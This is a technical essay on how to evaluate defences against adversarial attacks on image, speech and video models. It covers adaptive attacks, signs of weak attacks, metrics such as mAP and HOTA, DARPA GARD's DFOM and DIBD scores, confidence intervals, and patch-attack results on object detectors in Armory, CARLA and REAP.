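*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) challenges part of the conclusion that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Its tool breaks known adaptive attacks into reusable parts and searches for a combination that suits the defence. In tests on 24 defences, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack for ten models, and its attacks were about as strong or stronger for the rest. Its developers claim to have automated only some of the work. A person would still need to notice when a defence fails for a reason nobody has seen before, so the tool is best seen as a stronger first test.

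A harness can require both a fixed suite of attacks, run on every entry, and an adaptive attack, submitted as code so that others can repeat and improve it. The published score would then count an image as safe only if no attack succeeded on it. RobustBench works roughly like this, with AutoAttack as the standard test and a separate column for the lowest accuracy anyone has found. Armory has most of the necessary parts, since attacks are interchangeable and the software can save a result for each input, but the tester would have to combine the results from separate runs.

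The adaptive attack should preferably come from someone other than the defence's inventor, and GARD's Government Evaluator could fill this role. The attack should also be the last step of the evaluation. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to the use of test data, since the attacker needs another turn if the inventor changes the defence afterwards.

### Checks for a weak attack

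Someone who can't write an adaptive attack can still look for signs that the reported attack was too weak. The most useful sign is accuracy that stays up as the attacker's budget grows. With an unlimited budget the attacker can replace the image, so accuracy should reach zero. The defence based on error-correcting codes still had nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by half its range. An attacker with that budget can turn every image the same grey, and no model could then get more than about 10% right with ten equally common classes (author's arithmetic). The defence's inventors had presented the same curve of accuracy against budget as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy dropped quickly at first.

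Some of Armory's own results need this check. A 100x100 patch can contain a 75x75 one, so an attack with the larger patch should do at least as much damage. But on the undefended xView detector, one attack reduces mAP to 0.071 with the smaller patch and only to 0.076 with the larger. Another attack, on the detector with JPEG compression, reduces mAP to 0.146 with the smaller patch and 0.165 with the larger. In the speech scenario, an untargeted attack causes the same word error rate, 46%, at 20 decibels as at 30, although 20 decibels allows ten times as much noise power (author's arithmetic). Chance may explain the smaller differences, but these attacks probably didn't make full use of their budgets.

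A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is another bad sign, because the white-box attacker has all the information the black-box attacker has, and more. The k-winners-take-all defence makes the network's output change abruptly in response to tiny changes in the input, so the gradient is a poor guide for white-box attacks. Croce and colleagues used AutoAttack on a model with this defence and reduced its accuracy from the reported 52.4% to 18.50%. The black-box Square Attack accounted for more than ten points of the fall. When they restarted Square Attack 30 times, accuracy dropped to 7.40%. They have since added a warning to AutoAttack that appears when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks have finished.

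For the same reason, random changes shouldn't fool the model where a gradient attack fails, and a single-step attack shouldn't beat one with many steps. Transfer attacks are less useful as a check. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't normally disprove a claim of less than about 50% robust accuracy. The fixed patches in APRICOT have this limitation when a tester uses them on a new defence.

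The number of iterations also needs checking. In Armory's speech scenario, one attack tries to make the system transcribe a chosen phrase. The listed error rate is 0.63 after 100 iterations, 0.20 after 200 and 0.11 after 400. These figures seem to measure the distance from the attacker's phrase. If so, the attack had barely begun to work at 100 iterations. A tester should add iterations until the score stops changing, then try new random starts and a different type of attack, because the diverse ensemble appeared to settle at 10% before falling to zero.

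*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* recommends plotting accuracy against both the perturbation budget and the number of iterations or queries. It found that the ranking of two defences can reverse as either increases, so a comparison at one setting may not hold at another. It also considers a defence more resistant if it takes 100 iterations to break instead of ten. Athalye's team would disagree, and for Armory's attackers, who prepare offline, the accuracy at which the curve flattens matters more than how quickly it flattens.

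Evaluators should also check whether the attacker knew about the defence. The main results for mixup inference came from an attacker who didn't. The original evaluation also included an adaptive attack, but it did little better than the main attack against an adversarially trained model. This made Tramèr and colleagues suspicious, because knowing about the defence should help an attacker a lot. The original code ran several attacks that each failed and averaged the resulting images. Including the defence's blending step in every step of the attack reduced accuracy from about 57% to 43.9%. The model scored 42.5% without the defence, so the reported gain of about 14 points shrank to just over one (author's arithmetic).

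An attack may also differ from the standard one of the same name. In one paper, two versions of PGD that normally differ by a few percentage points had success rates of 8.5% and over 32%. The defence's developers had written their own attack code, which left out the standard step of normalising the gradient. They told Tramèr and colleagues that the omission was deliberate, but their paper didn't define PGD, so readers couldn't tell. Using a shared attack library such as ART reduces the risk of such differences, although an error in the library would affect everyone who uses it.

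None of these checks can show that a defence is robust. Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list of five signs might not cover every case of masked gradients, but it became common to treat a defence that showed none of them as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022, *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*) studied defences that add random noise inside the network and concluded that the list is not a conclusive test. The signs can be grounds for rejecting an evaluation, but a defence that shows none of them still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack.

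### Measuring the attacks themselves

Researchers who propose attacks, like those who propose defences, choose the models, settings and computing time for their own comparisons, which makes the results less reliable. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) addresses this by comparing more than 100 implementations of gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. It gives every attack the same maximum number of calls to the model and scores each by how close it comes to the best known solution. Only a few attacks did consistently well, and programming errors weakened many of the others or stopped them from running.

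Anyone building a harness therefore has to choose a good implementation of each attack and report which one they used, as well as naming the attack. However, AttackBench scores attacks relative to the best solution found by any attack in its collection. If all of them miss the same weakness, the scores won't reveal it, so a high-ranking attack may still fail on a new defence.

Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that the field has moved on to harder problems without fully solving even its simple ones. Their main concern is large language models, where the goals are less clearly defined and defences are harder to test. An image classifier's answer is right or wrong, and a norm sets an exact limit on how much an attacker can change the image, but whether a chatbot's answer is harmful is often a matter of judgement.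 Text also consists of separate words, so an attacker can't adjust it in tiny steps along a gradient, as they can with pixels.

Models that answer questions about images fall somewhere in between. Fox and colleagues kept their test well defined by changing only the image and using a standard accuracy score, but they compared the two models under only one type of attack, untargeted PGD. The model that lost less accuracy may be more robust, or PGD may be poorly suited to attacking it. Testing both models with a second kind of attack would help to tell which.

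## Scoring a defence so that tasks can be compared

Even with strong attacks, results on different tasks come in different units. A defence might add 30 points to a classifier's accuracy and 0.05 to a detector's mean average precision, and a tester can't tell from these numbers on which task it did better. GARD's scores, DFOM and DIBD, turn such results into ratios. Any ambiguity in a task's metric carries over into the ratio, so testers have to define that metric exactly.

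### Accuracy and attack success rate

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of inputs, but sources differ on which inputs to count after an attack. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, which documents IBM's extension of ART, calls a result on all samples "robust" performance and a result on only the samples the model got right before the attack "adversarial" performance.

In an invented example, a model classifies 80 of 100 unaltered images correctly. After the attack, it is still right on 30 of the 80 and wrong on everything else. Its accuracy under attack is 30% over all the images and 37.5% over the 80. The attack success rate varies even more:

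- 70% if every wrong answer counts, out of 100 images
- 62.5% if only new errors count, out of the 80 images the model first got right
- 50% if only new errors count, out of 100 images

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calculates attack success rate over all samples and describes it as robust accuracy seen from the attacker's side. That is correct only if the attacker also gets credit for errors the model would have made anyway. *SoK* (2024), a study of what attackers know, objects that such a rate rewards attacks on models that were already poor. For instance, Armory's So2Sat classifier misclassifies 41.7% of unattacked images (author's arithmetic), so an attack that changed nothing would have a 41.7% success rate. *SoK* proposes a relative score that is negative when an attack does worse than leaving the inputs unaltered.

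Researchers also differ on what counts as a successful attack. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) compares several definitions. One requires only that the attack change the model's prediction. If the model mistakes an airport for a harbour and the attack changes its answer to "airport", this counts as a success even though the attack corrected an error. Another definition requires the new answer to differ from the true label, so the same attack fails. The definitions give nearly the same results for accurate models and small changes, so the choice matters more for So2Sat than for the overhead-image classifier, which is 93% accurate.

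*Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, adds that some papers count an attack as successful only if it stays within a fixed number of queries. Two published attacks on the same ImageNet network have success rates of 92.2% and 100%, but a reader can rank them only if both teams enforced the same constraints.

The name of a metric can be misleading. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) defines "adversarial accuracy" as the share of wrong answers for white-box attacks and the share of correct answers for black-box attacks. But its white-box results list 0.0 for an undefended model under the strongest attacks, which makes sense only as a share of correct answers.

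For targeted attacks, Armory reports both the targeted success rate and accuracy, and both are necessary. If a patch makes a model label 30 airports as beaches and a defence changes those labels to "harbour", the targeted success rate falls to zero but accuracy doesn't improve.

### Scores for detection, tracking and speech

A detector outputs labelled boxes, which rarely match the true boxes exactly. Intersection over union (IoU) measures the fit by dividing the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the total area they cover. If a predicted 10x10 box lies three pixels to the side of the true one, the two share 70 pixels and cover 130, so the IoU is 0.54. At four pixels it is 0.43 (author's arithmetic). With the common threshold of 0.5, only the first box counts as a detection. A 100x100 box could be 33 pixels off and still count, so the same threshold allows far fewer pixels of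 error for small objects.

Mean average precision (mAP) also depends on the detector's confidence. The tester sorts the predicted boxes of one class from most to least confident. At each step down the list, *precision* is the share of the boxes so far that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the true objects found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over the classes. Some benchmarks also average over several IoU thresholds.

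In an invented example, an image contains two aircraft, and the detector reports three boxes. Ranked by confidence, the first and third boxes are correct. Precision is 1 after the first box and 2/3 after the third, so the average precision in its simplest form is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. If the false box had the lowest confidence, the average precision would be 1, because both correct boxes would rank above it.

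The mAP can therefore hide false detections. Armory Library's *metrics package* provides four separate measures, by default for boxes with a confidence and an IoU above 0.5:

- The *true positive rate* is the share of true objects that the detector finds and labels correctly.
- The *misclassification rate* is the share that it finds but labels wrongly.
- The *disappearance rate* is the rest of the true objects.
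- *Hallucinations* are the predicted boxes per image that match no true object.

In tracking, a system also has to recognise that the pedestrian in one frame is the same person as in the last. When there is only one pedestrian, Armory averages the IoU over all frames. For several at once, it uses Higher Order Tracking Accuracy, introduced by Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020), in *HOTA*. They argue that one of the older tracking scores, MOTA, gives too much weight to detection, and another, IDF1, to identity. HOTA gives them equal weight:

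HOTA = √(DetA × AssA)

Detection accuracy (DetA) is TP/(TP + FN + FP), where TP is the number of correct boxes, FN the number of missed boxes and FP the number of false boxes. Association accuracy (AssA) uses the same kind of fraction for identities. For each correct box, the numerator is the number of boxes of the same person that the tracker gave the same identity. The denominator is that number plus the boxes of that person that the tracker missed or gave another identity, plus any boxes it wrongly gave that identity. AssA is the average of these fractions over all correct boxes. Whether a box is correct depends on the IoU threshold, so the final score is the mean over 19 thresholds, as the survey *In Pursuit of Many* (2022) sets out.

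Suppose a tracker finds a pedestrian in eight of ten frames with no false boxes, but treats the pedestrian as a new person after the fourth detection. DetA is 8/10. Each identity covers four of the person's ten boxes, so AssA is 0.4 and HOTA is √(0.8 × 0.4) = 0.57. With one identity throughout, AssA and HOTA would both be 0.8 (author's arithmetic). Because HOTA is a geometric mean, a very poor component lowers it more than it would lower an arithmetic mean. Components of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3, whereas their arithmetic mean is 0.5. In Armory's results for several pedestrians, the undefended tracker scores 0.49 for detection and 0.62 for association, which gives a HOTA of 0.55.

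Speech recognition uses the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 1, because a recogniser can add any number of words.

### How DFOM and DIBD work

DARPA built both scores from four measurements of the same metric:

| | Attack | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| N | None | None |
| P | Yes | None |
| B | Yes | Baseline defence |
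| M | Yes | New defence |

The attack costs the undefended model N − P, and the new defence recovers M − P. The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the loss that the defence recovers:

DFOM = (M − P)/(N − P)

A defence scores 0 if it recovers none of the lost performance, 1 if it restores the original performance, and below 0 if it reduces performance further. The formula also works for error rates, where lower is better, because the top and bottom of the fraction both change sign.

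Defence Improvement over Baseline Defence (DIBD) compares the new defence's recovery with that of the baseline defence:

DIBD = (M − P)/(B − P)

A score above 1 means the new defence recovers more than the baseline. Dividing this fraction's numerator and denominator by N − P shows that DIBD is the new defence's DFOM divided by the baseline's. DARPA considered DIBD the better score for comparing scenarios because a scenario that is hard to defend lowers both DFOMs.

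DARPA also lists N − M, the loss that remains with the new defence, but warns that it can be small when both the attack and the defence are weak. If an attack lowers accuracy only from 93% to 90% and the defence does nothing, N − M is just three points, while DFOM is correctly 0. A weak attack can still make DFOM misleading, though, since a defence that regained two of those three points would score 0.67 (author's arithmetic).

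GARD's targets rose with each phase. The first number in each cell is for DFOM and the second for DIBD.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | over 0.3 / 1.3 | over 0.7 / 2 | over 0.95 / 3 |
| Sound | over 0.3 / 1.3 | over 0.7 / 10 | over 0.95 / 100 |
| Video | over 0.3 / 1.3 | over 0.7 / 10 | over 0.95 / 100 |

DARPA doesn't explain why the later DIBD targets are so much higher for sound and video. It may have expected the known defences for these media to be very weak. It also treated the targets as needing interpretation, since a defence could exceed one and still need too much computation to be practical.

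### The overhead images worked through

For the overhead-image classifier under the faint universal perturbation, Armory's figures are N = 93, P = 6 and B = 40, all in per cent. The attack lowers the score by 87 points and JPEG compression recovers 34 of them, which gives a DFOM of 0.39. JPEG compression was meant only as the baseline for other defences to beat, but it exceeds the first-phase target of 0.3.

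A supposed new defence with M = 60 recovers 54 points:

DFOM = 54/87 = 0.62
DIBD = 54/34 = 1.59

It meets both first-phase targets but neither second-phase target. The next table shows the robust accuracy a defence needs to meet each target (author's arithmetic).

| Target for images | Accuracy needed for DFOM | Accuracy needed for DIBD |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 32% | 50% |
| Phase 2 | 67% | 74% |
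| Phase 3 | 89% | 108% |

No defence can reach the final target, a DIBD of 3, because that would require 108% accuracy. Even a perfect defence, with M = N = 93, has a DIBD of only 87/34 = 2.56.

The value of B also comes from a grey-box attack, so DIBD is unfair to a new defence that is tested against an adaptive attack. Running an adaptive attack on JPEG as well would fix this, but it could change DIBD a lot. If B fell from 40% to 15%, the DIBD of the defence with M = 60 would rise from 1.59 to 6 without any improvement in the defence (author's arithmetic, with an invented B).

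### Where DIBD breaks down

Other baselines also limit the DIBD, as JPEG does at 2.56, because a perfect defence has a DFOM of 1 and its DIBD is therefore 1 divided by the baseline's DFOM. The final image target of 3 is out of reach whenever the baseline recovers a third of the loss or more. DARPA's example of a baseline was the "Madry defense", a form of adversarial training. Guo and colleagues tested such a model on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack, the undefended network's accuracy fell from 89.4% to zero, while the adversarially trained model's accuracy was 34.5%. Against this baseline, a perfect defence would have a DIBD of 2.59. AWP, the best defence in that test, had an accuracy of 50.3% under attack, which gives a DFOM of 0.56 and a DIBD of 1.46. If testers then adopted AWP as the new baseline, the highest possible DIBD would fall to 1.78 (author's arithmetic).

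For sound and video, the target DIBD of 100 requires a baseline that recovers less than 1% of the loss. Measuring such a small recovery takes a very large test set. When an attack fills a border covering 15% of each video frame, Armory's undefended classifier gets none of its 100 test videos right, and with video compression it gets one right. Its accuracy without an attack is 92%, so a perfect defence would have a DIBD of 92, just under the target. If the classifier had got two videos right with compression, the maximum would be 46, and if it had got none right, calculating DIBD would require division by zero.

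A worse problem arises when the baseline lowers accuracy, because DIBD then ranks defences in the wrong order. Under the universal patch on the overhead images, P is 23 and B is 21, so B − P is −2. A defence with M = 60 recovers over half the loss but has a DIBD of 37/(−2) = −18.5. A perfect defence would score even lower, at −35, while a defence that reduced accuracy to 17% would score −6/(−2) = 3.

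A comparison across Armory's scenarios shows that such cases are common. The last two columns are the author's arithmetic.

| Scenario and attack | N | P | B | DFOM of the baseline | DIBD of a perfect defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead images, faint perturbation (accuracy) | 93% | 6% | 40% | 0.39 | 2.56 |
| Overhead images, patch (accuracy) | 93% | 23% | 21% | −0.03 | −35 |
| Satellite detection, 75x75 patch, Masked PGD (mAP) | 0.284 | 0.071 | 0.094 | 0.11 | 9.3 |
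| Video, 15% border (accuracy) | 92% | 0% | 1% | 0.01 | 92 |
| Climate zones, 5% patch (accuracy) | 58.3% | 0% | 0% | 0 | Undefined |
| Speech, Kenansville attack at 20 decibels (word error rate) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.36 | −0.53 | −1.9 |

The DFOM column lets a reader see at once that compression helps against the faint perturbation, does little or nothing in most of the other tests, and makes the speech recogniser considerably worse. The DIBD column mostly reflects how bad the baseline is. A simple alternative, which isn't one of DARPA's, would be to subtract the baseline's DFOM from the new defence's instead of dividing by it:

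(M − B)/(N − P)

For M = 60, this gives 0.23 on the faint perturbation and 0.56 on the patch (author's arithmetic). The result stays meaningful even when the baseline has no effect or does harm, as long as the attack causes a substantial loss.

DFOM has its own weakness, which is that it can reward a team for replacing the baseline model with another undefended one. If a team swapped CARLA's colour-only detector for the undefended detector that also uses depth and called this a defence, its DFOM under the stronger patch attack would be (0.50 − 0.38)/(0.79 − 0.38) = 0.29, almost enough for the first phase (author's arithmetic). The team should therefore measure N and P again on its own network.

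DARPA defines the scores for one attack at a time, so defence A may beat defence B under one attack and lose under another. Combining the attacks input by input, as Carlini and colleagues also recommend, gives each defence a single value of M. P and B must also be calculated from the combined attacks. This method works only for attacks within one threat model, so it doesn't justify merging a patch and a faint perturbation if they are separate threats in the scenario.

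### How much of a score is chance

Armory's published tests often use 100 inputs or fewer, so luck in the choice of inputs can move a score considerably. If p is the measured accuracy and n the number of inputs, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 40% accuracy on 100 inputs, this is 40% ± 9.6 points, or from about 30% to 50% (author's arithmetic).

The formula fails at the extremes. When an attack fools the model on all 100 inputs, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as though nobody needed to test any further. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), which reports many rates close to zero, therefore uses the Wilson interval. With z = 1.96, it is

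[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 40 correct answers out of 100, the Wilson interval is 31% to 50%, nearly the same as the usual formula gives, but for none out of 100 it is 0% to 3.7% (author's arithmetic). *Position* (2025), a paper on error bars for tests of language models, likewise finds the Wilson interval more reliable for small samples. Both formulas apply to proportions of independent inputs, so neither is suitable for mAP or HOTA.

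Ratios can magnify these errors. If B = 40 on the overhead images came from 100 images, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 50%. Even if M and P were exact, the DIBD of the defence with M = 60 could then range from 1.23, which misses the first-phase target, to 2.25, which meets the second-phase target. With 225 images, the size of Armory's ready-made set of attacked overhead images, the range narrows to roughly 1.3 to 2.0 (author's arithmetic).

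A tester shouldn't combine four separate intervals, because all four measurements normally use the same images, and an image that is hard under one condition is often hard under the others. The tester can instead use the *bootstrap*: draw a new random sample of images from the test set, allowing repeats, recalculate N, P, B and M on it, and do this many times. The spread of the resulting DFOM and DIBD values shows how much they depend on the choice of images. This is easy for classifiers because Armory gives separate results for each input.

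DARPA similarly asked teams to present the scores as a histogram, and stated that the targets "must be in the 90th percentile" of values from random input samples. The wording doesn't make clear whether 90% of the samples must reach the target or only the best 10%. A defence whose DFOM values were spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8 would fail the second-phase target of 0.7 on the strict reading and pass on the lenient one. The strict reading makes more sense for a security test.

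### What the defence costs when nobody attacks

Neither DFOM nor DIBD includes the defended model's benign accuracy, since N is the accuracy of the *undefended* model. Two defences with M = 60 therefore get the same scores even if one classifies 92% of unaltered images correctly and the other only 62%.

The second defence is worth having only if attacks are common. *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) allows for this by including the probability that someone attacks a scene. It reports the drop on unattacked scenes separately, along with the defended model's accuracy over attacked and unattacked scenes together. If π is the share of attacked images, that combined accuracy is

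(1 − π) × benign accuracy + π × robust accuracy

The undefended classifier is 93% accurate on benign images and 6% accurate on attacked ones. The defence that keeps 92% benign accuracy is more accurate overall once attackers alter about 2% of the images, while the one that keeps 62% is more accurate only above 36% (author's arithmetic). These averages matter a great deal to the owner of a system that is rarely attacked, but may matter little to an attacker who can choose when to attack.

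The actual loss of benign performance varies. According to Armory, JPEG compression costs the overhead-image classifier one percentage point of benign accuracy but lowers the satellite detector's mAP from 0.284 to 0.232, a relative loss of 18% (author's arithmetic). In the CIFAR-10 tests by Guo and colleagues, AWP reduces benign accuracy from 89.4% to 79.9%.

A high DFOM target does limit such losses indirectly. An attacker can always leave an image alone, so a defended model's worst-case accuracy can't exceed its benign accuracy. On these figures, AWP could therefore never score above 79.9/89.4 = 0.89, and would miss the final target of 0.95 however well it resisted attacks (author's arithmetic). The lower targets of the first two phases leave much more room for a defence that reduces benign accuracy.

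Guo and colleagues split a change in accuracy into two measures, the share of images that the defence corrects and the share that it spoils. JPEG's loss of two points against the patch could mean that it spoiled 2% of the images and corrected none, or that it spoiled 12% and corrected 10%. In the second case, a defence that applied compression selectively might be worth trying.

Some defences reject suspicious inputs instead of classifying them. To score them, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* multiplies the attack success rate by the share of attacks that the detector misses. If an attack fools the classifier on 90% of images and the detector misses 20% of the attacks, the combined rate is 18% (author's arithmetic). But a detector that rejected every image would bring this rate to zero, so the tester also has to report false alarms on unaltered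 images. DARPA asked for false alarms and missed attacks as separate measures.

### Computing costs

DARPA wanted teams to measure the resources needed to train a defence separately from those needed to use it. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation once, whereas JPEG compression adds a little to every image. A defence that averages the predictions for 20 altered copies of each image needs 20 times as many predictions. In a hypothetical system that takes 10 milliseconds per prediction, processing the copies one after another would take 200 milliseconds, far too long for a camera that delivers a frame every 33 milliseconds, unless the hardware could process them in parallel. DARPA therefore asked teams to note how far they could parallelise the work. It also asked for the number of operations, the hours on standard hardware and the energy consumption, which matters for small battery-powered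 devices.

For the attacker, the call lists the access the attack requires, the number of queries and, for poisoning, the number of altered training items. These measures describe an attack better than computing time alone, because an attacker with a fast computer can easily wait an hour but may not be able to send a million queries to someone else's system without being noticed.

Armory records less than this. It has a basic timer for the model and the attack, and a profiler that breaks the time down by function but runs very slowly, according to Armory's documentation. Neither measures energy. The basic profiler in its successor, Armory Library, uses a Python timer to measure elapsed time, which depends on the machine and on whatever else is running on it. Laboratories comparing results should therefore each report a defence's time as a ratio to the undefended model's time on the same machine.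 This ratio can still differ between machines, but it is usually more informative than the time in seconds.

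## Working through object detection

An image classifier gives one answer per image, so an attacker can only replace a right answer with a wrong one. An object detector returns any number of labelled boxes, so it can fail in more ways. A *hiding attack* removes an object from the output, which might make a car drive past a stop sign. An *appearing attack* adds an object that isn't there, which might make a car brake for no reason. The attacker can also change an object's label or shift its box. An adversarial patch doesn't have to be on the object it affects, and some tests put it on a billboard beside the road.

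### xView: a small patch and an expensive defence

In the satellite scenario, the attacker wants to disable detection. Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation* covers two attacks on 100 test images. Masked PGD is PGD limited to the pixels inside a patch, and Robust DPatch is designed for detectors. Without an attack, the detector's mAP is 0.284, or 0.232 with JPEG compression.

| Patch in pixels | Masked PGD, no defence | Masked PGD, JPEG | Robust DPatch, no defence | Robust DPatch, JPEG |
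|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50x50 | 0.142 | 0.139 | 0.193 | 0.184 |
| 75x75 | 0.071 | 0.094 | 0.184 | 0.146 |
| 100x100 | 0.076 | 0.092 | 0.173 | 0.165 |

The smallest patch covers 1% to 3% of an image, depending on the image's size, yet under Masked PGD it halves the mAP. JPEG compression leaves the attacked score practically unchanged, at 0.139. But compression also lowers the score on unattacked images, so the attack reduces the defended detector's mAP by only 40%, compared with 50% for the undefended one (author's arithmetic). A tester who compared these losses would conclude that JPEG helps, although the detector is no better under attack. JPEG raises the attacked score in only two of the six row-and-column pairings, by about 0.02 each time.

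### DAPRICOT and APRICOT: the patch as a false object

The attacker in DAPRICOT wants the detector to report the patch itself as an object of a chosen class. The two main scores measure the attacker's success, so lower is better for the defender. *Target success* is how often the attacker gets the intended detection, and *target mAP* measures how well the detector finds the patches when scored against the attacker's labels.

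In Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, Masked PGD has a target success rate of 0.99 with or without JPEG compression as a defence. Robust DPatch's rate rises from 0.56 without the defence to 0.61 with it, but on 100 images that increase could easily be due to chance.

With large patches, compression seems to help slightly against Masked PGD, lowering target mAP from 1.00 to 0.91, but target success stays at 1.00. Every target mAP in the table is a multiple of 1/11 after rounding (author's arithmetic), which suggests that the software used an older form of average precision that samples the precision-recall curve at 11 levels of recall. If so, the improvement is a single step on a coarse scale.

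The scores for APRICOT's photographs of printed patches are much lower. Armory lists a target mAP of 5.70% without a defence and 4.59% with JPEG compression. For ordinary objects in the same photographs, mAP is 8.76% without the defence and 7.83% with it. These last two figures understate the detector's accuracy because APRICOT's labels for ordinary objects are incomplete, so a correct detection of an unlabelled car counts as a false positive.

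The patches caused a false detection in 38% of the photographs in MITRE's own test of Faster R-CNN, so the low target mAP doesn't mean that they are harmless. The mAP also penalises boxes that fit poorly or are ranked badly, which probably explains much of the gap between the two figures. JPEG compression reduces the target score by about a fifth and the object score by about a tenth (author's arithmetic), but this is only a transfer test.

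### What mAP hides in the CARLA scenes

CARLA's detection scenarios report mAP alongside the four measures of individual errors. The table gives Armory's results for the undefended colour-only detector on 20 street-level and 15 overhead test images.

| | Street, no attack | Street, Robust DPatch | Street, Adversarial Patch | Overhead, no attack | Overhead, Adversarial Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
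| mAP | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| True positive rate | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Disappearance rate | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Misclassification rate | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| False detections per image | 4.10 | 4.80 | 42.55 | 3.6 | 54.1 |

At street level, Robust DPatch lowers mAP by only 0.07 but doubles the share of objects that disappear. The attack probably pushes many correct boxes below the confidence threshold used for the true positive rate without changing their rank much, so they still count towards mAP.

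Adversarial Patch lowers mAP by a further 0.34 but the true positive rate by only another 0.08. The main difference is the number of false detections, about 850 over the 20 images compared with 82 without an attack (author's arithmetic). This matters to a car's designer because a system that still detects most pedestrians but also reports dozens of nonexistent objects needs a different remedy from one that misses pedestrians.

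Older results, from January 2022, show the contrast even more clearly. With a medium-sized patch, mAP fell from 0.48 to 0.24, although the detector found about as many real objects as before, with a true positive rate of 0.61 compared with 0.60. False detections rose from 1.2 to 12.4 per image. The test used only ten images, but the small and large patches produced the same pattern.

On overhead images, the stronger attack hides most of the objects and adds about 50 false ones per image. The weaker attack also does more damage than at street level. On the 20 overhead development images, it lowers mAP from 0.65 to 0.43 and raises false detections from 3.1 to 16.9. JPEG compression reduces the false detections to 9.0, but it also lowers the true positive rate from 0.57 to 0.45. Compression seems to make the detector report fewer boxes of every kind, so a tester who counted only false detections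 would mistake it for an effective defense.

Adding a depth camera produces one of the few clear successes for a baseline defence. Under Robust DPatch on the street-level test images, the defence raises the detector's score from 0.81 to 0.89, compared with 0.90 without an attack, for a DFOM of 0.89. Under Adversarial Patch, however, it raises the score only from 0.50 to 0.57, for a DFOM of 0.18 (author's arithmetic). Testing only with Robust DPatch, the weaker attack, would have made the defence look almost fully effective.

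### CARLA-GeAR: the same scene with three patches

*CARLA-GeAR* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2024) also uses the CARLA simulator, but places the finished patch in the simulated scene instead of inserting it into the image afterwards. Nine of its ten situations have patches on roadside billboards, and the other has a patch on the back of a truck. The researchers compute each patch on 100 images of the scene.

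Each situation has 50 test images in several versions, which differ only in what is on the billboard or truck. One version has the computed patch, another has a random patch and a third has no patch. Comparing the computed patch with the random one separates the effect of the attack from the effect of something colourful in view. The tool also covers image segmentation, depth estimation and 3D detection.

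For ordinary object detection, the team attacked Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet and compared two defences meant to neutralise the patch. Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, while Z-Mask finds unusually strong activity inside the network and covers the part of the image that causes it. The team also tested whether Z-Mask and two related methods, FPDA and HyperNeuron, could detect that an image contained a patch. These methods worked well in most scenes but poorly in two of the billboard scenes and the truck scene.

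Nesti and colleagues found their detection scores hard to interpret. The mAP barely fell under attack and made the defences appear to perform badly, but the images showed that the patches had an effect and that the defence masked them fairly accurately. The researchers suspect the cause is the simulator's labels, which are very detailed and can include partly hidden objects, and they conclude that the field needs metrics designed for this kind of evaluation. In Armory's older CARLA test, mAP halved although the detector still found the real objects, so mAP can overstate an attack's effect as well as understate it.

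The comparison didn't include attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. Its results are also hard to extend because later users can change the scene. For example, *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) reuses one of the billboard locations but places its own random objects there.

### REAP: patches on real traffic signs

REAP uses real street photographs and simulates only the patch. Hingun and colleagues prepared 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 photographs so that the patch could be adjusted to each sign's angle and lighting. The attacker has full access to the detector and may use five images per type of sign to compute one patch, which is then applied to every sign of that type. The attack succeeds if the detector misses the sign or gives it the wrong label.

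The evaluation covered three detectors, Faster R-CNN, YOLOF and DINO, each with ordinary and adversarial training. The table shows the percentage of signs missed, with the ordinary model first and the adversarially trained one second.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 / 3.1 | 18.5 / 21.0 | 14.1 / 9.4 |
| 10x10 inches | 15.4 / 3.8 | 33.7 / 22.5 | 32.0 / 1.8 |
| 10x20 inches | 22.4 / 6.1 | 42.7 / 27.1 | 35.4 / 1.2 |
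| Two of 10x20 inches | 50.0 / 13.9 | 72.8 / 57.7 | 62.8 / 3.6 |

The smallest patch raises the share of signs that the ordinary detectors miss by 11 to 18 percentage points, and adversarial training removes nearly all of that effect. With the largest patches, though, the adversarially trained YOLOF still misses more than half the signs. Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches on signs are less dangerous than earlier work suggested, partly because people would notice the larger ones.

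The oddest result is that adversarially trained DINO misses fewer signs with a patch than without one. The team suspects that the model overfitted to the patches used in training. They then attacked it with a new patch for each sign. This succeeded on only 2.7% of signs, and they tentatively accept that the model is robust. But if DINO has learned to treat a patch as evidence of a sign, a different kind of patch might still fool it.

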